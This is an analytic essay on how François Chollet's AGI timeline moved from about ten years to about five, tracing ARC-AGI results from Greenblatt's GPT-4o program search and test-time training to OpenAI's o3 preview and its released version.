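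Chollet regarded Cole's method and program search as two ends of one scale. Program search systems for ARC typically combined 100 to 200 basic operations into long, complicated programs. Cole's model had learned millions of building blocks in training, but test-time training combined them only in simple ways. He expected the best results from a method in between, with a large stock of learned building blocks and a much deeper search.

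Chollet's position in June 2024 was therefore less absolute than it can sound. He objected to models whose parameters stay frozen while they answer, which was how nearly everyone used them. He already believed that a language model that changed for each task was doing a form of program synthesis. When Patel asked about a sudden jump in scores, Chollet said only that they would find out.

### "Off-ramp" and the lost years

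Chollet told Patel that he saw language models as "an off-ramp on the path to AGI" because new money and talent were going to them instead of other ideas. The remark came up when he and Knoop were complaining about secrecy. Chollet said that AI laboratories had published all their best results until about four years earlier, when OpenAI ended the practice. He said OpenAI had also started a wave of enthusiasm for language models that "sucked the oxygen out of the room". He recalled that in 2015 or 2016 perhaps a thousandth as many people had worked on AI, yet progress had been faster because they explored more directions.

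In calling language models an off-ramp, Chollet was objecting to a field that had put nearly everything into one component. Although the phrase suggests that work on them is useless for AGI, he said later in the same interview that any successful ARC system would probably have to use deep learning, and language models in particular. He repeated the phrase to Carroll and added that researchers were stuck and needed "a reset".

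He also blamed OpenAI for delaying AGI by "probably like 5-10 years". The delay is relative to an imagined world in which laboratories kept publishing and spread their efforts more widely. For example, if AGI would have arrived in 2030 in that world, it would arrive between 2035 and 2040 in this one. Chollet did not say when AGI would have arrived without the delay, so nobody can calculate a forecast from this estimate.

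Chollet's estimate of a five-to-ten-year loss is hard to justify. By his account, the damage began about four years earlier, so even a complete halt to useful research would have set the field back by only about four years. His estimate therefore assumes that the diversion would continue for some time. It also leaves out what the boom might contribute, such as cheaper computing power, more researchers and money for projects like his. Chollet offered no calculation for the figure, and Patel did not challenge it.

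### What would change his mind

Patel asked what GPT-5 would have to do to convince Chollet that it was on the path to AGI. Chollet replied that he would need to see "a critical mass of cases" in which a model adapted on the spot to a task that was new relative to its training data. He said he would apply the same standard to any AI technique, so he had not ruled out language models on principle.

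Chollet told Patel he was "pretty skeptical" that a language model would reach 80% on ARC within a year, by June 2025, but he said more than once that it might happen. If it did, he would want to know how, because a developer could generate so many practice puzzles, hundreds of millions of them, that some would match the hidden tasks. A high score would then prove little. When Patel asked again whether 80% within a year would mean that AI was on track for AGI, Chollet answered, "Quite possibly, yes," but he wanted the model to have trained only on information that was not meant to anticipate the test.

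Chollet had named a score and a condition in advance, which few sceptics do. The condition is harder to check than the score because companies rarely disclose all their training data. The public ARC tasks were also on GitHub, the code-sharing website, so they would end up in language models' training data anyway. He also said that a system that solved ARC from core knowledge alone would be a huge milestone but not necessarily AGI.

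His clearest forecast was about jobs. Patel asked him to imagine that AI had automated remote work such as programming within five years. Chollet answered that the number of software engineers would instead rise over those five years. He believed programmers constantly dealt with new problems and used language models mainly to copy snippets of code, as they had earlier used the question-and-answer site Stack Overflow. He said companies would no longer need software engineers if models could solve unfamiliar software problems.

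Patel kept asking when in an ordinary working day a manager would notice that a new programmer was a language model. Chollet said it would probably be the first day, but his only concrete suggestion was to send the programmer an ARC puzzle. This was his weakest part of the interview, because he explained the difference between skill and intelligence well but couldn't name a task in a real job where it would show.

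### Greenblatt's 50% with GPT-4o

Soon after the interview appeared, Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, tested its claims. He had heard about ARC a few days before Patel recorded the conversation. On 17 June 2024, he reported a score of 50% on ARC's public evaluation tasks in *Getting 50% (SoTA) on ARC-AGI with GPT-4o* (Greenblatt, 2024; "SoTA" stands for state of the art). He had used GPT-4o, an ordinary OpenAI language model, without further training, and spent six days and about $40,000 on the work.

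The system worked as follows:

1. It gave GPT-4o each task both as images and as text, including lists of the cells that made up each shape.
2. The prompt contained examples, carefully written by hand, of how to reason from the demonstrations to a rule and from the rule to a program in the Python language.
3. GPT-4o wrote about 5,000 different programs for the task.
4. The system chose the 12 programs that came closest to the correct grids, showed GPT-4o what they had actually produced, and collected about 3,000 attempts to correct them.
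5. A computer ran the programs on the demonstrations. Those that got every demonstration right voted on the test grid, and the three grids with the most votes became the system's answers.

Greenblatt ran the system on 100 randomly chosen public evaluation tasks that he had not used for development, so his 50% score has a standard error of about 5 points. With two answers per task instead of three, the score was 48%. On the easier training tasks it was 72%.

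Each doubling of the number of programs added about 3 percentage points. The best prompt alone scored 30% with 1,024 programs and 34% with 2,048. GPT-4o would have had to write about 100,000 programs per task to reach 50% that way, so the corrections in the fourth step greatly reduced the number of programs needed. Greenblatt estimated that even the full system would need about two million programs per task to reach 70%, his guess at what typical online workers would score.

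Commenters soon challenged the claim to a record. The earlier best score of 34% came from the hidden tasks, and they pointed out that the same system had scored 52% on the public ones. Greenblatt replied that he would not have claimed a record had he known this, and he edited the post. Others suspected that GPT-4o had seen the public tasks during training. Greenblatt answered on the Redwood Research blog that results on a new set of unpublished tasks showed no serious sign of this. According to ARC Prize (2024), a version of his system that wrote 2,048 programs per task scored 43%, the top result on the organisation's leaderboard for systems allowed to use commercial models.

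What the result meant for Chollet was a harder question. He had told Patel that language models were not building new programs on the fly and could only fetch stored ones. Greenblatt argued that anyone who accepted his result had to give up one of three claims:

- Scoring 50% on ARC takes at least some learning during the test.
- Choosing among several thousand candidate programs does not count as learning.
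- Language models never learn while they answer.

He gave up the third. Several thousand attempts are far too few unless the model already comes close to the right program. Fifty basic operations allow 15.6 billion six-step programs, so 8,000 random guesses have roughly one chance in two million of including any particular one. GPT-4o evidently did most of the narrowing of possibilities for each task.

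Chollet responded that the system was an example of what he had been recommending. He wrote that writing many programs, running each one and keeping those that work is program synthesis, and that the language model was guiding the search. He called the combination of a language model and a code interpreter "obviously" neurosymbolic, meaning it joins a neural network to a system that follows exact rules.

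Chollet had already taken this position during the interview. Patel had described an early version of the project, which was then scoring about 25% with a different model, and asked whether program synthesis might turn out to be a language model with a code interpreter. Chollet replied that adding an interpreter was "great" and legitimate. However, he had predicted a system that was mostly search, with neural networks suggesting the next step. In the actual system, GPT-4o wrote whole programs, and the search consisted of many attempts and one round of corrections.

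Greenblatt objected that the claim that AI needs neurosymbolic methods means very little if every system with a Python interpreter counts as neurosymbolic. Human programmers need an interpreter too. A commenter answered that a language model could still disprove the claim by reading an ARC task and writing out the finished grid without running any code. That was a fair test, and GPT-4o was far from passing it.

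A reader suggested that the intelligence lay in the clever set-up. Greenblatt replied on Redwood Research's blog that he and GPT-4o each deserved some of the credit, since the system would have been much worse without careful design and would not have worked at all without a model of that quality. Another reader said that 5,000 attempts looked more like luck than reasoning and asked for a system that needed fewer than 500. Greenblatt reported that an improved version scored 36% with about 256 programs per task.

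The result counts against Chollet's description of language models more than against his proposal for reaching AGI. A model that can only retrieve stored programs should not be able to write correct new ones for half of these tasks, even with thousands of attempts. But GPT-4o needed those attempts, the interpreter and the human preparation, and by Chollet's standard of efficiency it still learned very poorly compared with a person who solves the puzzle in a few tries.

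Unlike Chollet, Greenblatt expected scale to solve ARC as it had solved other benchmarks, and he gave an 80% chance that the next generation of models would substantially raise the score. He attributed many of GPT-4o's failures to weaknesses other than reasoning. For instance, it could not read the colours in images of grids larger than about 12 by 12, and its code was full of small counting errors. This undercuts Chollet's claim that unfamiliarity was the only thing holding the models back. Four months later, in *How to Beat ARC-AGI by Combining Deep Learning and Program Synthesis*, Knoop and Chollet (2024) still maintained that deep learning was not enough to beat the test.

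### No number of years for AGI

When Carroll mentioned experts who thought AGI was close, Chollet said the timing was very difficult to predict because no existing technology would become intelligent simply by growing. Somebody would have to invent something new. This did not mean that AGI was far away, he said, and the invention might even come the following year, perhaps through the ARC contest. He concluded that "it's unpredictable because it doesn't exist yet".

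Chollet scorned forecasts that likened GPT-3 to a middle-school pupil, GPT-4 to a high-school pupil and GPT-5 to a postdoctoral researcher. He thought language models had plateaued the year before because developers had run out of data, and that developers would not find even twice as much. He told Carroll that GPT-5 would probably come out at the end of 2024 and would be "a big disappointment", not meaningfully better than GPT-4.

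"Possibly next year" is compatible with the May post, in which Chollet had ruled out human-level learning for five years only if progress continued at the old pace. An invention that changed the pace could come at any time. But someone who knew only one of these remarks would have had a very different idea of what he expected from someone who knew only the other.

In August he gave the keynote at AGI-24, a research conference in Seattle. The talk appeared online in October as *It's Not About Scale, It's About Abstraction* (Chollet, 2024). He recalled the excitement of early 2023, when people were hearing that ChatGPT would make them a hundred times more productive or replace them. He argued that situations that look entirely new can usually be understood by recombining a modest number of reusable ideas, and that machines would need both deep learning and program synthesis to do this. The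 talk's published outline lists Greenblatt's score among the leading ARC results but has no entry on when AGI might arrive.

In 2025 Chollet recalled that his earlier estimate had been about ten years, but he did not give that figure to Patel or Carroll. A ten-year estimate in mid-2024 would have meant AGI around 2034. That is consistent with the May post, but so are estimates of 20 or 40 years.

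## September 2024 to April 2025: reasoning models and the ARC results

In September 2024 OpenAI released o1-preview, its first reasoning model. In December a preview of its successor, o3, scored 87.5% on unpublished ARC tasks, compared with 5% for GPT-4o. Small teams with very little computing power had meanwhile passed 50% by retraining a model on each puzzle. Chollet later cited these results when explaining why he expected AGI sooner.

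### ARC scores up to o1-preview

ARC Prize tests commercial models on the 400 public evaluation tasks and on one of the two withheld sets of 100. It calls this set "semi-private", because the tasks pass through the companies' servers during a test and could leak. The other set is fully private and reserved for contest entries. ARC Prize published these scores on ARC-AGI-1:

| System | Announced or tested | Public tasks | Semi-private tasks |
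|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 2020 | 0% | – |
| GPT-4o | 2024 | 9% | 5% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 2024 | 21% | 14% |
| o1-preview | September 2024 | 21% | 18% |
| o3 preview, low compute | December 2024 | 82.8% | 75.7% |
| o3 preview, high compute | December 2024 | 91.5% | 87.5% |
| Released o3, medium setting | April 2025 | – | 53% |

The commonly cited scores of 5% for GPT-4o and 21% for o1-preview come from different sets of ARC tasks. On one set, GPT-4o scored 9% and o1-preview scored 21%. On the other, GPT-4o scored 5% and o1-preview scored 18%.

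Reasoning models made a modest start on ARC. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an ordinary language model from Anthropic, did as well as o1-preview on the public tasks and took about 20 seconds per task. ARC Prize's *OpenAI o1 Results on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024) reports that o1-preview took more than four minutes per task and needed 70 hours for all 400.

OpenAI had trained o1 by reinforcement learning on chains of reasoning but disclosed few details. ARC Prize supposed that the rewards came from checking answers in mathematics and programming and from human ratings in less exact subjects. It accepted that writing out intermediate steps helped a model adapt, since each step could use a different stored program. But it described o1 as a move from memorising answers to memorising reasoning, and predicted that such systems would still struggle with problems that needed entirely new reasoning.

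By early December, ARC Prize viewed o1 more favorably, citing it and AlphaProof, Google DeepMind's system for proving mathematical theorems, as working examples of AI that had moved beyond pure deep learning by adding program search.

### The 2024 contest

The first ARC Prize contest ran from June to November 2024. Each entry had 12 hours to solve the private tasks on a single graphics processor, without internet access, so it could not use a commercial model. The best score on these tasks rose from 33% to 55.5%. MindsAI, led by Jack Cole, achieved the top score but was ineligible for a prize because it did not share its code. The ARChitects took first place with 53.5%. No team reached the 85% needed for the grand prize.

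A second leaderboard allowed commercial models and about 1,000 times as much computing power. Jeremy Berman came first with 53.6% on the semi-private tasks. ARC Prize's *2024 Progress on ARC-AGI-Pub* describes his system as an evolutionary search in which a language model wrote up to 500 candidate functions per task over several rounds. Berman kept the candidates varied so the search would not settle too early on one kind of answer.

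Chollet and colleagues were surprised that the two leaderboards ended so close together, and took this as a sign that good methods mattered more than massive computing power. The comparison is rough because the entries faced different hidden tasks. The result also raises doubts about ARC as a measure of intelligence, since specialised programs that used little computing power were now solving much of the test. Chollet wrote in December that a large combination of low-compute contest entries could score 81% on the private tasks.

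### Fitting a model to one puzzle

The ARChitects and MindsAI both relied on test-time training. Akyürek, Damani and colleagues (2024), in *The Surprising Effectiveness of Test-Time Training for Few-Shot Learning*, gave a detailed account of one version, which works as follows:

1. Developers first train a language model on many generated puzzles, so that it is familiar with the format and with common kinds of rule.
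2. When a new task arrives, the system turns its demonstrations into practice puzzles. If there are three, it hides the output of one and asks the model to work it out from the other two, then repeats this for each of the others. Because the system has the hidden output, it can correct the model.
3. The system makes more practice puzzles by altering these. Three puzzles become six if it also swaps the order of the two remaining demonstrations, and 48 if it turns and mirrors the grids in all eight possible ways. Exchanging colours adds many more. Akyürek and colleagues stopped at 250 per task.
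4. A short round of gradient descent fits the model to the practice puzzles. The changes go into a small set of extra parameters, called an adapter, and each task gets its own.
5. The adapted model answers the real test several times, with the grids turned or mirrored differently each time. The system turns the answers back and submits the two most common.

Turning a grid can change the rule. For example, a quarter turn clockwise changes "everything falls to the bottom" to "everything slides to the left." The practice puzzle remains solvable because all its grids turn together.

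This procedure raised an 8-billion-parameter model's score on the public evaluation tasks from 18.3% to 47.1%. Akyürek and colleagues removed parts of a smaller version and found that most of the gain came from the practice material. The system solved 55% fewer tasks without the turned, mirrored and recoloured puzzles, and 24% fewer when all tasks shared one adapter.

The researchers also tried test-time training on BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of difficult language and logic problems. Most of these are in words, so the system could not rotate them to make extra practice material, as it could with ARC's grids. Overall accuracy rose from 50.5% to 57.8%, though it fell on one type of logic problem. Test-time training therefore works outside ARC, but the much larger gain on ARC depended partly on the symmetry of grids.

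*Don't throw the baby out with the bathwater* (Cole and Osman, 2025) is MindsAI's own account of its system, which retrained the whole model for each task instead of adding an adapter. One version scored 5% on the private tasks with a frozen model, 13% when the team took a vote among the frozen model's answers for rotated and mirrored grids, and 39% when they also retrained it on each task. These results broadly confirm what Chollet had told Patel in June about Cole's earlier system, although he had put the score without retraining at only 1 or 2%.

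However, the 11% limit that Chollet and colleagues gave for frozen models that predict grids directly looks too low. Their leaderboard listed Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 14%, and a larger model that Cole and Osman tested reached 18% with voting alone. Frozen models therefore scored well above zero, though still far below adapting models.

Cole and Osman also found that models needed prior practice on ARC-style puzzles. Their larger model had practiced on only about a tenth of the training puzzles. It beat the smaller one when both models' weights were fixed, but with test-time training it scored 26% and the smaller model scored 39%. Chollet's formula lowers a system's intelligence score for such practice.

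### Adding program search

Program search tends to do better on puzzles with an exact rule, such as counting or copying a fixed number of cells, and direct prediction on puzzles that require recognising a shape or pattern. A computer can also test a candidate program on the demonstrations, but it cannot check a predicted grid this way.

A simple way to combine program search with an adapted model is to run the search first. If it finds a program that reproduces every demonstration, the system runs that program on the test input. Otherwise, the system submits the grid that the adapted model predicts.

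In joint work with another team, Akyürek and colleagues scored 53.0% on the public tasks by test-time training alone and about 62% after adding a program-writing model. The combined system slightly exceeded the 60.2% average of the online workers in LeGris and colleagues' study, but it scored only 47.5% on the semi-private tasks. ARC Prize treats a gap of more than 10 points as a sign of overfitting to the public tasks, so the semi-private score is the better guide to the system's ability.

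Chollet and colleagues wrote that only entries combining approaches could compete for the top score, because the best single-approach entries reached about 40%. The MindsAI result casts some doubt on this. Cole and Osman describe a system that predicts grids directly, and a more developed version reached 58%, the highest private score of the year. They had also tried having the model write programs, but that method did worse in their first trials.

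The two sides also disagreed about what had succeeded. Cole and Osman considered it a victory for deep learning, since the method still used a neural network trained by gradient descent and only the timing of the training was new. Chollet still saw retraining for each task as related to program search. Both sides agreed that a frozen model was not enough. For the date of AGI, whether the solution counts as deep learning matters less than that two small teams had found one that worked.

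Chollet and colleagues predicted that within 12 to 24 months every leading AI system would use program synthesis or a related kind of test-time search. The idea lasted in the contest, and *ARC Prize 2025* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2026) described the defining theme of the following year as the "refinement loop", in which a system repeatedly improves its solution to one task.

### The o3 preview

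OpenAI announced o3 on 20 December 2024, and Chollet published his analysis the same day in ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024). ARC Prize had tested a preview version on the semi-private tasks at two settings chosen by OpenAI. In the low-compute setting, o3 made six attempts at each task and scored 75.7%, at an estimated $20 a task. In the high-compute setting, it made 1,024 attempts at each task and scored 87.5%, at thousands of dollars a task.

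According to the published totals, the low-compute run produced 33.5 million tokens for the 100 tasks and the high-compute run produced 5.7 billion. Both averaged about 56,000 tokens per attempt, so OpenAI had increased the number of attempts without making them longer. Using about 172 times as much computing power raised the score by 12 percentage points, or about 1.6 points per doubling. Greenblatt's GPT-4o system gained about 3 points per doubling, although points are harder to gain near the top of the scale.

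Chollet called o3's result "a genuine breakthrough" and wrote that everyone's intuitions about AI would have to change. He thought o3 could adapt to tasks it had not seen before, which no GPT model had done to this extent, and that no amount of computing power would have brought GPT-4 to the same score. In June 2024 he had doubted that a language model would reach 80% within a year. The high-compute run reached it in six months, although it far exceeded ARC Prize's $10,000 spending limit.

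Chollet did not think o3 was AGI. Even with 1,024 attempts, it failed about 9% of the public tasks, including some that people find very easy. In one of these, which the software developer Simon Willison described on his weblog, the solver has to draw lines between pairs of single blue squares and make a rectangle blue if a line crosses it. Early tests also suggested to Chollet that o3 would do much worse on ARC-AGI-2, the harder version he was preparing.

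Chollet still gave no date for AGI, but he proposed another way to recognise it. He wrote that AGI will have arrived when people can no longer create tasks that are easy for ordinary humans but hard for AI. This standard is more demanding than passing any particular test, because testers can keep looking for weaknesses.

### Had o3 prepared for the test?

OpenAI told ARC Prize that it had trained the o3 preview on 75% of the public training tasks, or about 300 puzzles. A post on the discussion forum LessWrong, *ARC-AGI is a genuine AGI test but o3 cheated*, argued that training on these tasks defeated the purpose of the test.

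Chollet replied that the training tasks are meant to be trained on. They introduce the format and the basic concepts, while every hidden task follows its own logic. As far as he could tell, OpenAI had not generated additional ARC-style puzzles. An OpenAI researcher said that the ARC tasks were a tiny fraction of o3's training data, and the company denied working specifically on the test.

The rules allowed o3 to train on these 300 tasks, and the contest teams had trained on far more puzzles, so "cheated" is too strong a word. But the training does make the result harder to interpret. In June Chollet had wanted a high score from a model that had not trained on anything meant to anticipate ARC, and these tasks were meant to do that. ARC Prize acknowledged that it had not tested a version of o3 without this training, so nobody could tell how many points the training added.

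The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus objected in *o3 “ARC AGI” postmortem megathread* that o3 had received no outside scientific scrutiny, and that nobody would know how important the advance was without it. ARC Prize had run the test itself and released o3's attempts at the public tasks for others to study. This partly answers his objection, but outsiders could not examine the model or its training data.

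### An encyclopaedia for every puzzle

Toby Ord (2025), an Oxford University researcher, calculated that o3's 1,024 attempts at a single task came to about 43 million words, roughly the length of the *Encyclopaedia Britannica*. His ten-year-old child could solve such puzzles in about four minutes. Ord accepted that o3 had achieved something, but said this was "not how intelligence solves the puzzle".

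Ord's objection is serious by Chollet's own standards. In September, ARC Prize had written that a system that eventually got the right answer might look intelligent, but not if it needed 100 guesses first. The high-compute run made ten times that many attempts.

The low-compute run is harder to dismiss, because o3 lost only 12 points when OpenAI cut the number of attempts from 1,024 to six. Most of its score therefore did not depend on making a huge number of guesses. Even so, six attempts at 56,000 tokens each come to about 250,000 words for one small puzzle. ARC Prize conceded that people were cheaper, at about $5 a task, but expected the cost of AI to fall quickly.

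ARC Prize has revised its price estimates twice. It first estimated about $20 a task for the low-compute setting and, according to Sherwood News' *OpenAI's record-breaking test score might have cost $30,000 per puzzle*, about $3,400 for the high-compute setting. In March 2025 it switched to the prices of o1-pro, an expensive OpenAI model, which raised the estimates to roughly $200 and $30,000. In December 2025 it switched to the lower prices of o3-pro, which reduced them to $26 and $4,560. All of these are estimates of what a customer would have paid, because OpenAI had not disclosed its own costs for the runs.

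Using the March prices, Ord also found that o3 was barely above the o1 models' trend line, and he suggested that training on ARC tasks could explain the small advantage. In his earlier analysis, which used the original prices, o3 had clearly beaten the trend. The later correction brought the figures close to their original level, which removes much of the support for this argument. The objection about efficiency still stands because the amount of text o3 wrote does not depend on prices.

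Forethought's *Inference Scaling & the Log-x Chart* (2025), an essay by Ord, describes o3 as part of a wider change in how companies improved their models. They had found it difficult to keep making progress by training ever larger models, and were now using more computing power on each answer instead. Their published charts made progress look steady, but the horizontal axis was logarithmic, so each equal gain along a straight line required multiplying the computing power.

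### Chollet's explanation of o3

Chollet wrote that OpenAI's o-series models, unlike ordinary language models, could recombine their stored programs into a new one for the task at hand.

Chollet described a chain of reasoning as a program written in ordinary language. For an ARC puzzle, the steps might be to find the largest shape, note the colour of the single cell, repaint the shape that colour, and erase the cell. He supposed that o3 searched through many possible chains, backtracked when one failed, and used a second model to judge which were promising. He compared this to AlphaZero, DeepMind's game-playing system, which searches through possible moves and uses a neural network to decide which to explore.

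Chollet had not seen how o3 worked. "For now, we can only speculate," he wrote, and he inferred the search partly from the enormous amount of text and money o3 used on each task. Those figures don't settle whether he was right, because attempts of equal length are what one would expect if a single model had written 1,024 separate answers and the system had then picked one, with no second model guiding the work.

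OpenAI said that o3 came from further scaling the reinforcement learning behind o1. If so, the model might have learned to write better chains of reasoning and to start again when it detected a mistake. Chollet could call this search too, since the model considers several possibilities before it answers. But he had by then applied the idea of program search to Greenblatt's Python programs, to retraining a network on each puzzle and to reasoning in English. He was using the term so broadly that it was becoming difficult to say what kind of success would have counted against his view.

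Chollet pointed out two differences between o3 and the method he had recommended. o3 wrote its programs in English, which a computer cannot run to check the output, so another model had to judge them, and that judgement might fail on unfamiliar problems. He also believed that o3 depended on chains of reasoning written or labelled by human experts, whereas AlphaZero had learned chess without human examples.

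In June 2024, Patel's friends expected deliberate reasoning to be fairly easy to add to language models. OpenAI released its first reasoning model three months after the Patel interview and announced a much stronger one three months after that, which fits the friends' forecast better than Chollet's. Chollet may have been right that larger models alone would not adapt to new tasks, but he misjudged how soon someone would find a way to make them adapt.

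### Ten thousand times the scale

In January 2025 Chollet argued that scaling had already been tried. Developers had scaled up pre-training roughly 10,000-fold, but scores on ARC had stayed near zero until test-time search arrived. The scores behind this claim, listed in his December 2024 analysis, were 0 for GPT-3, close to 0 for GPT-4 and 5% for GPT-4o. In 2020 a brute-force program with no machine learning had already beaten all three scores.

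The argument against pre-training alone is strong. If scaling it up 10,000-fold adds 5 points, each tenfold increase adds 1.25, and reaching 75% at that rate would take 56 more tenfold increases. Scores need not follow a straight line, but nothing in the record up to GPT-4o suggested that a sudden rise was near.

Claude 3.5 Sonnet is an exception to "near zero". It had no special training in long chains of reasoning, yet it scored 14% on the semi-private tasks, nearly three times GPT-4o's score. Ordinary models were improving on ARC before o1 appeared, although slowly and from very low scores.

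The argument also doesn't show that pre-training was unimportant. By Chollet's account, a pre-trained model guided o3's search and supplied the pieces that the search recombined. In experiments with test-time training, Akyürek and colleagues found that larger models did better while frozen, but that models with 1 billion and 3 billion parameters scored the same after retraining on each task. So on ARC, adaptation could make up for some of the difference in size. The experiments didn't test whether a small model could match o3 on a wide range of unfamiliar problems.

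Developers were beginning to overcome the obstacle Chollet had named in 2024, which mattered for his timeline. While they were only making models larger, he could expect little progress towards AGI as he defined it, however much money they spent. Once models could adapt while they worked, money and engineering might improve that ability too.

### The released o3 scores lower

OpenAI released o3 to the public in April 2025, and ARC Prize tested it again. According to ARC Prize's *Analyzing o3 and o4-mini with ARC-AGI* (2025), o3 scored 41% on the semi-private tasks at the low reasoning setting and 53% at the medium one, well below the preview's 75.7%. At the high setting, it answered only 37 of the 100 tasks and got 82% of those right. ARC Prize left that result off the leaderboard because the answers that came back first tended to be for easier tasks.

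ARC Prize explained that the two versions were different models. The released o3 could process images and was tuned for conversation and other product uses, and OpenAI said this model had less computing power available for each answer. OpenAI had not trained it directly on ARC, although its training data from the internet probably included some of the public tasks.

The December test had left open whether practice on the 300 ARC training tasks explained o3's advance. That practice cannot explain all of it, because the released o3 scored 53% without direct ARC training, while the full version of o1 had scored about 31%. Ord estimated that the released o3 kept about half of the preview's gain over o1, and was impressed that it did this at a much lower cost. The retest can't show how much of the other half came from ARC training, because the model and the computing power had also changed.

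It also means that no product anyone could use ever had the 87.5% score. The high-compute run showed someone estimating when AGI will arrive what was possible at great expense, but the 53% was a better measure of what OpenAI could offer its customers four months later. That was still more than ten times GPT-4o's score. A smaller model released at the same time, o4-mini, scored 42% at its medium setting.

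### "Non-zero fluid intelligence"

In 2020 Chollet had said that by the time machines reached human level on ARC, they would probably be close to human level in fluid intelligence. The o3 preview scored above the average online worker, so he had to either accept that conclusion or treat ARC scores as weaker evidence of fluid intelligence than he had thought.

Chollet lowered his AGI timeline estimate. In a post of 6 January 2025, which Willison reproduces, he wrote that people did not appreciate how simple ARC-AGI-1 was. He called it the most basic possible test of fluid intelligence and said a system that failed it had almost no ability to deal with unfamiliar situations. A system that passed, he wrote, had "non-zero fluid intelligence" and was doing more than applying memorised skill, but passing "says rather little about how intelligent your system is", or how close it is to human intelligence.

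## August 2025: the estimate falls from about ten years to about five

In August 2025, in a second conversation with Patel, Chollet said he expected AGI in about five years. He said that a year earlier he would have answered "ten years-ish".

He may have settled on the new figure before August. On 3 April he and Knoop discussed AGI timelines in The MAD Podcast's *Chasing Real AGI* (2025). The same segment covered how soon models would master ARC-AGI-2, the harder version of the test, which ARC Prize had released in March.

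### How far the date moved

Chollet's estimate of about ten years in August 2024 put AGI around August 2034. His estimate of about five years in August 2025 put it around August 2030, four years earlier. The other year of the five-year drop is the time that passed between the two estimates.

Both of his figures were approximate. If "ten years-ish" means eight to twelve years and "about five" means four to six, the earlier estimate pointed to 2032 to 2036 and the later one to 2029 to 2031. The date could therefore have moved earlier by one to seven years.

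The ten-year figure is also a recollection, and nothing Chollet told Patel or Carroll in 2024 confirms it. Later events often change how people remember their old forecasts, so his actual estimate in 2024 may have been longer, shorter or too vague to put in years.

Chollet's May 2024 post is firmer evidence because he wrote it at the time. In it, he ruled out human-level learning before about May 2029 if progress stayed slow. His new estimate of about August 2030 is later than that, so comparing it with the post alone would not show that he had changed his mind.

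### Why he expected AGI sooner

Chollet's first reason was that models could now adapt while they worked on a task, as test-time training and o3 had shown. He still did not believe that larger models would be enough. According to The Decoder, he pointed out in June 2025 that even GPT-4.5, one of OpenAI's largest models, scored only about 10% on ARC-AGI-1. Ordinary language models had grown 50,000-fold over those years, according to ARC Prize's page about the newer test, *ARC-AGI-2*.

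He also thought researchers were now pursuing the right ideas, which comes close to withdrawing his "off-ramp" complaint about where money and talent were going. If the field had returned to promising work after only a year or so, much of the five-to-ten-year delay he had blamed on OpenAI would never happen. That alone could account for a four-year change in his estimate, although Chollet did not present the change as a calculation.

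Finally, he thought some team might find the core of the solution within a couple of years. If that means by about August 2027, his estimate leaves three more years to turn the discovery into AGI. In August 2025, the invention he had told Carroll was still needed did not yet exist. His five-year estimate therefore depended on a judgement about how close researchers were to a discovery, which is much harder to check than a trend in test scores.

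Chollet pictured the result as many systems that share what each of them learns. For example, suppose a thousand copies each took a year to learn a different trade, no faster than a good apprentice. If they could pass their skills to one another, every copy would know a thousand trades by the end of the year, far more than any person.

He still rejected the idea of an intelligence explosion, as he had since 2017. This is compatible with his view on sharing, because sharing gives each system more skills without necessarily making it better at acquiring new ones.

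### What was still missing in June

On 16 June, two months before the estimate, Chollet spoke at AI Startup School, an event in San Francisco run by the start-up investor Y Combinator. His talk, which the Y Combinator Startup Podcast published on 3 July, is the fullest account from that summer of what he thought researchers still had to invent.

Chollet divided abstraction, the ability to see what different cases have in common, into two types. One type compares things by how close they are on a continuous scale. Two photographs of cats are closer to each other than to a photograph of a lorry, and a system that measures such distances well can recognise a cat it has never seen. He thought perception and intuition relied on this type, and that transformers, the kind of neural network used in language models, were very good at it.

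The other type compares structures and looks for an exact match. The same sorting procedure can rank runners by time and arrange books by title, even though these look like different jobs. Measuring distance is little help here, because two procedures can be nearly identical and give opposite results. If a programmer changes a single "greater than" to "less than" in a sorting program, the list comes out backwards. Chollet said in the Y Combinator talk that transformers were "still not a good fit" for this type, and that developers would struggle to train one to do something as simple as adding long numbers digit by digit.

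Language models could already get around that weakness by writing a short program for a computer to run, as GPT-4o had done in Greenblatt's system, but Chollet's claim was about what the network can do reliably by itself. The workaround also fits his larger argument, since he wanted to combine the two types of abstraction and thought researchers who relied on only one would make little progress.

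The Decoder describes the system he proposed, which would work somewhat like a human programmer:

1. Deep learning extracts reusable pieces of program from large amounts of data and stores them in a library.
2. When a new problem arrives, a neural network quickly suggests which pieces look promising and how they might fit together.
3. A search procedure tries out combinations and assembles a program for that problem. The network's suggestions keep the number of combinations manageable.
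4. If the solution contains a new piece that could be useful elsewhere, the system adds it to the library.

Since 2019, Chollet had recommended using a neural network to guide program search. The growing library was now a larger part of the plan, and he had founded Ndea with Knoop to build such a system. His estimate that some team could find the core of the solution soon was therefore also a view about his own company's prospects. Founders usually have to believe that their problem can be solved in a reasonable time, though that doesn't make his estimate wrong.

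### Patel's objection: models do not learn on the job

Patel doubted that AGI was so close, because models do not learn on the job. He had explained his view that June in an essay for the Dwarkesh Podcast (2025), whose guests had given him estimates ranging from two years to 20. He disagreed with people who believed that the AI of the day would change the economy more than the internet had, even if all progress stopped. He thought large companies were slow to use language models because it was hard to get ordinary human-like work out of them, not because managers were old-fashioned. The models lacked some basic abilities, he argued, above all continual learning.

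Patel had spent more than a hundred hours trying to build small tools with language models to help edit his podcast. After a month in the same job, a human editor might know that this host cuts small talk, keeps awkward pauses if they are funny, and dislikes titles that end in a question mark. Nobody has to write these rules down, and the editor gets better every week. A language model normally starts each new session with the same parameters as the last. The user can put notes in the prompt, but someone has to know what to include, and many of a skilled worker's habits are hard to put into words.

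This objection applies to the advances that had encouraged Chollet. In the ARC contests, test-time training fitted a model to one puzzle, and the system then returned to the original model for the next. A reasoning model's long chain of text doesn't change its parameters. Both methods let a model adapt for a few minutes, but neither gives it a lasting skill.

By Chollet's definition, this is a serious gap. A system that picks up new skills as efficiently as a human has to retain them, or it will have to relearn them from scratch each time. ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2 do not test for this, because every task is separate and a system that forgets everything between puzzles loses no points.

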